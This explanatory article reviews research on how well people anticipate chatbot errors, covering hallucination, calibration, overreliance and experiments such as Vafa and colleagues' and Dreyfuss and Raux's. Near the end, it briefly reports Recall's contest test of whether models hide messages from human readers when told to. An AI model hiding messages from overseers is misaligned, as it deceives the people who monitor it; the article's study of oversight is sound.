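# How well people anticipate chatbot mistakes, and what that means for human oversight

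## What does it mean to anticipate a chatbot's mistakes, and how is it measured?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers written questions in ordinary language. Chatbots make mistakes, and as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the companies that offer them tell users to check important answers. Nobody can check everything, and a user who did would gain little from asking, so people have to judge when to doubt a chatbot. They can anticipate a mistake, by judging before they see an answer whether the chatbot will get the question right, or detect one, by judging afterwards whether the answer is wrong. Human oversight, which means people monitoring, checking and overriding automated systems, depends on at least one of these abilities and often both.

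### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Every such chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that developers fit to an enormous amount of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In later stages, developers train the model to follow instructions, be useful and avoid certain kinds of output. To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

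Pretraining rewards text that resembles the training text, and true sentences and plausible false ones can resemble it equally well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) work out which errors follow from this even if every training sentence is true. (A "hallucination" is a confident, plausible falsehood.) Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so models learn them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't infer it if the training text never mentions it. But the words "was born on" still call for a date, so the model produces one.

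Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the text generator as a true-or-false classifier, which counts a sentence as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, no such classifier can tell the real date from the 364 others. They show that, under their assumptions, a generator's error rate is at least roughly twice the classifier's. They also derive a rule of thumb in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

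These bounds apply to models that have only been pretrained. Later training reduces errors, and web search can too, but the tests developers use to compare models encourage errors by rewarding guesses. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining (declining to answer or admitting ignorance) earns zero. If a wrong answer lost one point, answering would score better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. With a three-point penalty, the threshold would be 75%. Developers who select models by their scores on the usual tests therefore favor models that answer even when they are unlikely to be right.

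In a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, requesting a reply only if the answer was known. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Each was a well-formed date, and a reader could not have told from the text alone that it was false.

### Why the same question gets different answers

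The birthday example also shows that a model's answer can change from one run to the next. This is mainly by design, because the software normally draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a 30% probability comes up about three times in ten. Answers can vary even when operators switch this off and always take the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round. Adding 0.1 to an astronomically large number and then subtracting the large number gives 0, but subtracting the large number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such differences are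 usually tiny, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

Whether a chatbot will get a question right may have no yes-or-no answer, because it can succeed on one run and fail on another. If it would be right on seven runs out of ten, the best possible forecast is 70%, and even someone who gives that forecast will see it fail on some runs. An experiment that grades one run per question includes this luck in its results. Detection avoids this problem because it involves judging a particular answer that is already on the screen.

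### Overall accuracy, anticipation and detection

Suppose a housing charity uses a chatbot to draft replies to 100 tenants' questions, and 90 of the drafts are correct. That overall accuracy rate is useful to a manager, but it doesn't show which ten tenants are about to get bad advice. People who say they "know how good" a chatbot is usually mean they know its overall accuracy, and it is easy to confuse this with being able to tell which questions it is likely to get wrong.

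The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's online game *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is a simple test of anticipation. Players read a question and enter the probability, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4 will answer it correctly. In a detection task, they would also see the answer and judge whether it is right.

A person can be able to anticipate a chatbot's mistakes but not detect them, or detect them but not anticipate them. A lawyer may know that chatbots sometimes invent court cases on obscure points, yet be unable to tell an invented case from a real one without looking it up. Someone who can't predict whether a chatbot will solve an equation may still catch a wrong solution in seconds by substituting it back in. The effort required to detect mistakes also varies widely, from reading an answer and finding it odd to checking each claim against a source.

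The judgment an overseer needs depends on the job. An overseer deciding what to delegate has no answers to inspect yet, so they have to anticipate mistakes. The chatbot's overall accuracy is enough for this decision only if they will delegate all or none of the work. A caseworker with time to check 20 of the 100 drafts has to rank them by how likely they are to be wrong. The questions alone may be enough for that, which is anticipation, or the caseworker may skim the drafts for anything suspicious, which is a rough kind of detection. Approving a draft before it goes to a tenant requires more careful detection. Knowing that the chatbot usually handles rent arrears well may help, but it doesn't show whether this particular letter gives the right deadline.

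People have had long practice anticipating one another's mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) say human errors are fairly easy to guess because they tend to occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, cluster together (one calculus mistake suggests more), and get worse with fatigue, and because people often admit when they don't know something. They argue that language models offer none of these cues and make errors in seemingly random places with no drop in confidence. That is a strong empirical claim, but even if the errors do follow some other pattern, they become difficult to anticipate once the cues people rely on with each other stop working.

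Having a person at the point of approval is usually called "human in the loop", but the term is used loosely. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, which asks only for human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. Mitchell and colleagues attribute some of the confusion to the merging of three traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent accidents; in autonomous weapons, to authorize grave actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback and labels for training. For chatbots, the relevant meaning is the one in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), where a person reviews, validates or approves the output before anyone acts on it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) uses "on the loop" for humans who supervise without controlling each decision. Since they don't check every output for mistakes, as a person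 in the loop must, they need to know which ones to check.

Neither arrangement guarantees that the person accomplishes anything. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the decisions, rather than being a formality or a symbolic gesture. The distinction also matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

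### Calibration and discrimination

Once people state their expectations as probabilities, researchers can score them on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of someone who reports 75% confidence across many trials and is ideally calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the questions the model gets right than to the ones it gets wrong. (Steyvers and Peters, following psychologists, call it sensitivity.) They are writing about confidence in one's own answers, but the same measures work for a person or software forecasting whether a chatbot will be right.

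Four caseworkers forecast in advance how likely the chatbot is to draft a correct answer to each of the charity's 100 questions, and 90 of the drafts turn out to be correct. Ana says 90% for every question. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts are useless for finding the ten bad drafts because she rates them the same as the good ones. Ben says 60% for each of the 90 questions the chatbot gets right and 50% for each of the ten it gets wrong. His numbers are far too low, but he separates the two groups perfectly. Carla says 95% for 80 questions, of which the chatbot gets 76 right, and 70% for the other 20, of which it gets 14 right. Dan says 50% for every question.

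| Forecaster | Calibrated? | AUC | Average log loss | Bad drafts among the 20 with the lowest forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana (always 90%) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.325 | 2 on average, picking at random |
| Ben (60% or 50%) | No | 1.00 | 0.529 | 10 |
| Carla (95% or 70%) | Yes | 0.72 | 0.281 | 6 |
| Dan (always 50%) | No | 0.50 | 0.693 | 2 on average, picking at random |

AUC, short for "area under the curve" after a graph that yields the same number, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

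AUC = P(success rated higher) + ½ × P(tie)

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Ana scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AUC does not depend on the forecasts' absolute values. Only their order matters, so Ben would get the same score if he said 99% and 98%.

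Log loss scores the probabilities themselves. If a forecaster gives probability *p* that the model will be right, the penalty for that question is

−ln(*p*) if the model is right, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is wrong,

and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Saying 50% costs −ln(0.5), or 0.693, whatever happens. That makes 0.693 a natural benchmark, and Carlini tells players of his game that they can be sure of 0.69 by never moving off 50%. The penalty rises steeply for confident misses. A player who gives the model a 0.1% chance and then sees it succeed pays 6.9, ten times the cost of a shrug.

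Log loss reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it summarizes overall performance but doesn't show how much each contributed. Ana scores better than Ben, although Ben is better at identifying which drafts to check. Log loss also depends on how good the model is. Someone who always says 98% about a model that is right 98% of the time gets a log loss of about 0.10, even if they can't tell which questions it will get wrong. As models improve, beating 0.693, the score for always saying 50%, becomes easier and is weaker evidence of skill. A more demanding comparison is with a forecaster like Ana, who knows only the model's overall accuracy.

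Poor calibration and poor discrimination need different fixes in oversight. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) observes that bad calibration leads a user to misread a confidence score, whereas a score with no discrimination carries no information. A supervisor who knows Ben's track record could correct for his calibration by reading his 60% as "fine" and his 50% as "check this", but no such correction would make Ana's numbers more informative. Calibration still matters when a decision depends on the size of the risk, for instance when a 2% chance of a wrong eviction date is tolerable but a 20% chance is not.

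### Overreliance and underreliance

AUC and log loss score people's predictions about a chatbot. Researchers use the term reliance for what people then do with its output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of overreliance as adopting an output that is wrong or delegating to a system when one should not. People adopt wrong output when they fail to detect the mistake or don't check for one. Misplaced delegation is often a failure to anticipate mistakes. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct output or doing by hand what the chatbot would have done properly. Both terms describe behavior, which may not match how much a person trusts the chatbot. For example, a caseworker who distrusts it may still send out its drafts unread when rushed.

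*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A high rate of good outcomes does not show that people are doing this. If the charity sends out all 100 drafts unread, 90 tenants get good advice and there are ten cases of overreliance. If it throws all 100 away, there are 90 cases of underreliance and no overreliance. Nobody has told a good draft from a bad one in either case.

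These definitions count every error equally, however serious its consequences. Accepting a wrong answer to a pub-quiz question and accepting a wrong eviction deadline are each one case of overreliance, and spending an hour redoing a correct draft is one case of underreliance. The right balance between the two for an organization depends on how much harm a missed mistake would do and how much effort checking takes.

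## How well do people predict where a chatbot will succeed or fail?

Players of Carlini's forecasting game gave the probability that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would solve each of 28 tasks. According to the game's results page, other players' average log loss on 26 of the tasks was worse than 0.693, the score for always saying 50%. The mean across all 28 was about 1.40.

The table shows some of the tasks. The last column converts each loss into the probability that a player would have to assign to the actual outcome to get the same score.

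| Task | Average log loss | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France | 0.12 | 89% |
| Integration by parts (calculus) | 0.56 | 57% |
| Best move in chess | 1.39 | 25% |
| Restaurant bill | 1.81 | 16% |
| Best move in tic-tac-toe | 2.22 | 11% |

A mean log loss of 1.40 is very poor, but a player with real insight can score that badly because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A player who always leaned the wrong way, giving every actual outcome a probability of about 25%, would score about 1.40. A player who only ever said 99.9% or 0.1%, and leaned the right way on four tasks out of five, would score about the same. Correct predictions would add almost nothing to this second player's loss and each miss would add 6.9, for an average of 1.38. If GPT-4 solved half the tasks and the player erred equally often in both directions, the player's AUC would be 0.80,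 which indicates good discrimination despite terrible calibration.

The results of two players on Carlini's site show how much a player's score depends on confidence. One was 99.9% sure about 13 tasks, and was right about ten and wrong about three. This player's average loss was 1.23, with the three misses accounting for 60% of the total. On the other 25 tasks the average was 0.55, which is better than always answering 50%. The second player never gave the actual outcome less than about a 10% chance and averaged 0.85. The two leaned the right way about equally often, on 15 and 14 of the 28 tasks, so the second player scored better mainly by being less confident.

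The tasks were also unusual. Carlini made the game for people who speak confidently about what language models can do, and asks readers to send in questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses". A sensible general impression of GPT-4 will mislead people more often on such questions than on ordinary requests. The players were volunteers, too, and may not resemble other users. The game is good evidence that its players were far too confident about these tasks, but it doesn't show that they ranked the tasks worse than chance, because average losses aren't enough to calculate an AUC.

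### What people infer from one answer

People who use a chatbot regularly have seen it handle some questions, and they extrapolate from those to others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure this. They call the rule by which people extrapolate the human generalization function. In their notation, b(x | f) is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) is the same belief after the person has seen f's answer to a different question, x′. What they wanted to know was how far, and when, the answer to x′ moves the belief about x:

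Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The study used 16,347 questions from two collections that developers use to test models. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects in 57 tasks. The 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard contain reasoning puzzles and other problems that its creators picked because language models struggled with them. Participants from Prolific, a website for paid surveys, first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. Each participant went through 15 such pairs. The survey didn't name the model, so participants couldn't use what they had heard about GPT-4 or its competitors.

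In a pilot with randomly paired questions, seeing a chatbot's answer to one question usually didn't change people's minds about whether it could answer the other. A chatbot's knowledge of a television sitcom, for example, has no obvious bearing on whether it can do arithmetic. To find more pairs that would change people's minds, Vafa and colleagues ran their survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so. They then drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. They collected 18,972 examples, including a final round for testing. They got at least eight responses for each of the 492 test pairs and used the majority response.

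After training, BERT distinguished the test pairs that changed people's beliefs from those that did not with an AUC of 0.81. This figure measures how well BERT predicts people's reactions, not how well people predict chatbots. A baseline that used only whether the chatbot had answered the first question correctly reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised that to 0.69. People's extrapolations are therefore fairly predictable, and they depend on more than whether two questions share a subject.

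People were more likely to change their beliefs about whether a model would answer another question correctly after seeing it make a mistake than after seeing it succeed. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT's predicted chance of a changed belief averaged 0.46 when the model had answered the first question wrongly and 0.32 when it had answered correctly. Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable, since a person who expects a right answer learns more from a wrong one. Difficulty also seems to matter. BERT predicted that people would be unlikely to revise their forecast for a complex chemistry question after seeing a model answer a basic question about color correctly, but more likely to revise it if the model got the color question wrong. One participant's explanation for a response was "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

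### How a better model can do worse

Developers normally compare models on a fixed set of questions. Let p(x) be the share of question x in the test, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's score is then

Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f(x)).

On a test like this, a model that can answer everything another model can answer will never score lower than the other. But outside the test, people decide what to give a model, partly according to what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of question x among the questions that people give to model f:

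Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

Now a model affects its score in two ways, through its answers and through the questions people choose for it.

One example has two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. After trying A, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic. After seeing B solve a multivariable problem, the user assumes it can do all the math and gives it all 300 questions.

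| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy on the questions it gets | 100% | 67% |

B correctly answers every question that A does, yet its accuracy in use is lower. Whether the user is worse off with B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the formula leaves out. B gives the user 100 more right answers than A and 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user is equally well off with either. If it does three times as much harm, switching from A to B leaves the user worse off by the equivalent of 200 right answers.

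Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible whenever the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. They assume that people ask the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Real users are unlikely to choose questions this badly, so the proof doesn't establish how often reversals happen. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a related economic argument that productivity depends on whether users can find the areas where a model is reliable, and that a model that is very good on average can be hard to use if they can't.

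### Did people expect too much of GPT-4?

To see whether stronger models really do mislead people, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them. They needed a score that could reflect the cost of mistakes. If y is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and b is the person's belief that it will be right, their weighted accuracy for one question is

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

A person whose confidence in the model is b scores b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong. Someone who is 70% confident, for example, scores 0.7 if it is right and 0.3α if it is wrong. The weight α is how much worse it is to use a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. A person who weighs the two this way should use the model only if b ≥ α(1 − b), which means b must be at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% if α is 1, 90% if α is 9 and 99% if α is 99. To keep the scores between 0 and 1, Vafa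 and colleagues divide the average by the highest value it could have reached.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
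| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

The figures in parentheses are the models' sizes in billions of adjustable numbers. GPT-4 scores best at the 50% threshold but worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small model, scores best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so a more capable model may produce worse results when the stakes are high.

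The table only weakly supports that conclusion. At 99%, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, and GPT-4 still ranks first at 90%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a weighted version of log loss, GPT-4 again came last at 99% but ranked first at 95%. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the table gives no margins of error. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions a model gets wrong, and a strong model gets relatively few wrong.

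Wrong answers dominate the scores in the 99% column, so each score is close to people's average doubt that the model would correctly answer the questions it fails. A score of about 0.38 therefore means that people gave the model, on average, roughly a 62% chance of getting those questions right. That average differs by a percentage point or two across the eight models. A person who insists on 99% confidence would not use a model they were 62% sure of, but the weighted accuracy never applies the threshold to individual beliefs. It therefore can't show that cautious users would give GPT-4 more questions that it fails.

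GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold is no better evidence that people understood it because, as with log loss, a more accurate model can improve the score without anyone getting better at anticipating its mistakes. With α at 1, someone who gave every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly, whichever model was answering, would score 0.476 for a model that is right 40% of the time and 0.572 for one that is right 80% of the time. Those two scores span almost the whole range in the column, although this person has no idea which questions either model will fail.

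The beliefs in this comparison are also simulated. No participant predicted whether GPT-4 would get these particular questions right. BERT predicted whether seeing one answer would change a person's mind, and the researchers estimated the new belief from one of two survey averages, depending on whether that answer was right or wrong. Using averages probably removes some of the differences between questions that discrimination depends on. It may also explain why GPT-4 came last at 99%. A better model gets the first question right more often, which raises the simulated belief in its other answers, including the wrong ones. Real people may well react that way to a single correct answer, but they usually see more than one before deciding what to delegate. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how people combine several answers.

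Some individual failures are more persuasive than the averages. Participants who saw a correct answer to a problem about household saving became more confident that the model would solve a line of basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, which had solved the saving problem, got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of soccer players as they traded places but failed on a very similarly worded problem, though people could reasonably expect it to solve both.

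### People are easier to predict than chatbots

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without the simulation, using high-school chemistry questions and puzzles that involve working out the order of three objects. Language models and fifteen people answered some of the questions. Other participants saw one answer and estimated the chance that the same person or model would get another question right. They knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which.

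The researchers sorted 585 of these estimates into three groups: below 30%, from 30% to 70%, and above 70%. When participants judged people, the estimates were a reasonable guide, and accuracy rose with confidence. The relationship was less clear for language models. Models were right more often than people on questions that participants expected them to fail, and wrong more often on questions that participants expected them to get right. Such forecasts can lead people to rely on models too little in some cases and too much in others.

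This is better evidence than the main table because it compares people's own forecasts with what happened, but it covers only two narrow kinds of question and fifteen human answerers. Participants also didn't know when they were judging a machine, so it doesn't show what they believe about AI in particular. It suggests that inferences that work tolerably well for people work less well for language models, even when opinions of AI don't affect them.

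He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found a similar gap with a later model, GPT-4o. Participants first made their own choices in economic problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus if they came close to GPT-4o's average choice. In every problem, participants projected human choices onto the chatbot, and their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In a second version of the experiment, participants predicted other people's choices and were substantially more accurate.

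These problems have no correct answers, so the participants were predicting GPT-4o's behavior rather than its mistakes. He and colleagues found no evidence that participants with more experience of generative AI made more accurate predictions. This is a reason to doubt the common hope that ordinary use is enough to teach people what to expect from chatbots. It doesn't rule out learning from experience, since people who use a chatbot to edit emails may never see how it handles a gamble.

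### Newer experiments

There seem to be no published experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which people predict, question by question, whether a current model will be right, except for studies that test people before and after teaching them. Researchers have measured related skills instead.

The closest experiment is in Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The experiment used 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups that were variations on it. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might be followed by the same question about a sports car. Because the paired questions are so similar, the first answer should be more informative than it would be for most pairs in Vafa and colleagues' survey. Even so, the first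 answer alone left room for improvement, since participants predicted more accurately when they could also read GPT-4's explanation of it.

Hong and Roth told participants to predict what the model would answer, regardless of what they thought was true. This makes the result hard to compare with a forecast of correctness. A participant who knew all the right answers and assumed that GPT-4 did too would have had a score equal to GPT-4's accuracy, without knowing anything about its weaknesses. If participants expected GPT-4 to make a mistake but didn't know the right answer, they could not have known whether to predict a yes or a no. GPT-4 was also an old model by 2026.

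People who work with a chatbot see dozens of answers, and they might correct a bad first impression as they go. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how quickly this happens. Each of the 240 participants completed 30 rounds with an AI assistant, split among checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to fix its accuracy on each task. In each round, participants either accepted its output or acted on their own, and the researchers tracked how accurate participants believed it to be.

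Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. For example, someone might expect 80% accuracy and hold this belief as firmly as if they had already seen the assistant get eight out of ten answers right. They then see ten more answers, of which only four are right. Bayes' rule in effect pools the two sets, giving 12 right out of 20, or 60%. A person who moves half as far would still expect 70%.

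Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh. That seems too strict, because the same system does both tasks and its performance on one is some evidence about the other. But carrying beliefs over can mislead users when reliability differs a lot between tasks, as it did here. Users who have seen the chatbot do well on grammar then trust its travel advice too much, and because they update slowly, they continue to do so for a while.

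The amount of evidence probably explains why this seems to conflict with the finding that most of Vafa and colleagues' random pairs changed nothing. A single answer about a sitcom tells people little about arithmetic, but a run of answers gives them an overall impression of the assistant that they apply to other tasks. Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output. But those beliefs were about its accuracy on a task as a whole. A participant could have judged this exactly right and still been unable to say which answers would be wrong, like Ana, who gave each of the charity's questions a 90% chance.

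By far the largest set of forecasts is even less specific. It comes from a contest run by the company Recall and reported in its *Model Arena* (2025). Before OpenAI released GPT-5, 158,175 people made 7.8 million predictions about whether it would beat 50 other models at various skills. They were right 65.9% of the time, which Recall presents as a sign that people were "more right than wrong". But GPT-5 won 65.8% of the matchups, so anyone who picked it every time would have done about as well.

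Prediction accuracy varied widely by skill. Participants were right 82.1% of the time about which model would hold more firmly to its ethical boundaries. They did badly on deceptive communication, which tested whether models would hide messages from human readers when told to. They expected GPT-5 to be the more deceptive model in 72% of matchups, but it was more deceptive in only 24.4%. Recall asks whether the minority who bet against the crowd on this skill had understood something, since 76.6% of their predictions were correct. However, betting against GPT-5 every time would have been right almost as often, in 75.6% of matchups.

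## What do people base their predictions on?

Most people who have to predict what a chatbot will get right know little about how it works, so they may rely on what they know about how other people perform. They may assume that a chatbot will struggle with questions most people fail, and that one that makes an absurd mistake will be less reliable at everything else. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the assumption that tasks that are hard for people, or seem similar to them, are also hard or similar for an AI.

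### Judging a chatbot like a student

Dreyfuss and Raux start from the theory behind school exams. A test-taker has an ability, θ, which the examiner can't observe directly, and each question has a difficulty, δ, which the examiner knows. The chance of a right answer, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

They also assume that the strength of the evidence from a single answer depends on the question's difficulty. As questions get harder, a strong test-taker's success rate falls more slowly than a weak one's, so a right answer to a hard question is better evidence of ability than a right answer to an easy one. A wrong answer to an easy question is better evidence of low ability than a wrong answer to a hard one, because both test-takers often fail hard questions, but the weak one fails easy questions many times as often as the strong one.

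Suppose a strong test-taker answers 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, while a weak one answers 88% and 12% correctly. An observer who initially thinks a test-taker is equally likely to be strong or weak sees one answer and updates that belief using Bayes' rule.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the test-taker is strong | Expected success on another hard question |
| --- | --- | --- |
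| Nothing yet | 50% | 31% |
| Easy question, right | 53% | 32% |
| Easy question, wrong | 14% | 17% |
| Hard question, right | 81% | 43% |
| Hard question, wrong | 36% | 26% |

The easy failure and the hard success move the observer most. This is sound reasoning about a person, because the observer knows which questions are hard for people. With an AI, the observer has to guess. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the guess as a mixture:

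perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Someone with a λ of 1 treats the AI exactly like a person, and someone with a λ of 0 knows what is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux derive λ from the person's uncertainty. In their model, the user starts from how hard a task is for humans, then adjusts using a rough impression of the AI. The rougher the impression, the less the user adjusts, and the closer λ is to 1.

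On this account, projection can be a reasonable response to ignorance, and Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether it is a bias. A user who ignored how hard tasks are for humans and judged the chatbot separately on each kind of task would avoid false generalizations but learn very slowly. Which approach works better depends on how closely the chatbot's errors match what humans find difficult.

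### Expectations about math problems

The theory predicts that people will expect an AI to do worse on questions that are harder for humans, and that they will react most when it fails an easy question or gets a hard one right. Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, publicly registered both predictions before running the experiment.

The test used 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to the end of high school, taken from TIMSS, an international series of school math and science tests. Dreyfuss and Raux gave them to adults online and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. They also gave ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) each problem once. ChatGPT got 82% right, and people got 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard a problem was for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT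 would solve it.

Other participants then each tried to solve ten problems. For every problem, 911 of them estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered it correctly, and 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. Neither group heard about the other, so nothing prompted them to compare ChatGPT with people.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, almost exactly its true success rate. But their forecasts fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. When 10 percentage points more people failed a problem, participants rated ChatGPT's chances 3.2 points lower (a slope of −0.32). For a human test-taker the slope was −0.65, and that decline was justified. Like Ana in the charity example, these participants knew the chatbot's overall accuracy, but they varied their forecasts with how hard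 the problems were for people, which didn't predict ChatGPT's success. They expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Their forecasts were still somewhat related to ChatGPT's results, but much less than forecasts about people were to people's results.

The shallower slope for ChatGPT might mean that participants only partly projected. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest instead that participants saw ChatGPT as something like a person who is very good at math. Among the most optimistic tenth of the participants who were judging people, the slope was −0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT. This comparison is suggestive at best, because people who give consistently high probabilities have little room to vary them. Selecting the optimists would therefore flatten the slope even if this explanation were wrong.

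To test the second prediction, the researchers showed each participant one right or wrong answer to either a very easy or a very hard problem. The participant then revised a forecast for a different hard problem. Raux explains that this problem was always hard because forecasts for ChatGPT on easy problems already averaged over 90%, which left little room for them to rise. Both effects appeared. A success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations of ChatGPT by roughly 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, while a failure on an easy problem lowered them by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hard successes impress people, but much weaker evidence that easy failures put them off.

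The flat error rate describes ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, on those problems. The finding about people doesn't depend on that error rate, because participants made their forecasts without knowing how ChatGPT's errors were distributed. But they made those forecasts in December 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people.

### All or nothing

People who delegate work see the results and could learn from them. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore ask which arrangements would last if a firm projected fully and kept learning. Suppose the firm gives only the hard tasks to an AI, which does them better than its staff. The firm concludes that the AI has more ability than its staff and must also be better at the easy tasks, so it hands those over too. If the AI does worse than the staff on the hard tasks, the firm stops using it. A firm that never uses the AI gets no results that could change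 its mind. Under full projection, the only stable arrangements are therefore to give the AI all the tasks or none, even when dividing the work would be best.

In an experiment in August 2024, participants chose whether to give math problems to a person or to an AI. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants completed 30 rounds with each set, and after each choice they saw whether the answer was right. At the end they made a final choice for ten problems of each kind.

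| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Half of the participants met the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half met a "black box", which the instructions described without any human traits. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to weaken projection. Fewer participants chose the AI for everything with the black box than with Morgan (15% versus 34%), and more made the best choice (73% versus 55%).

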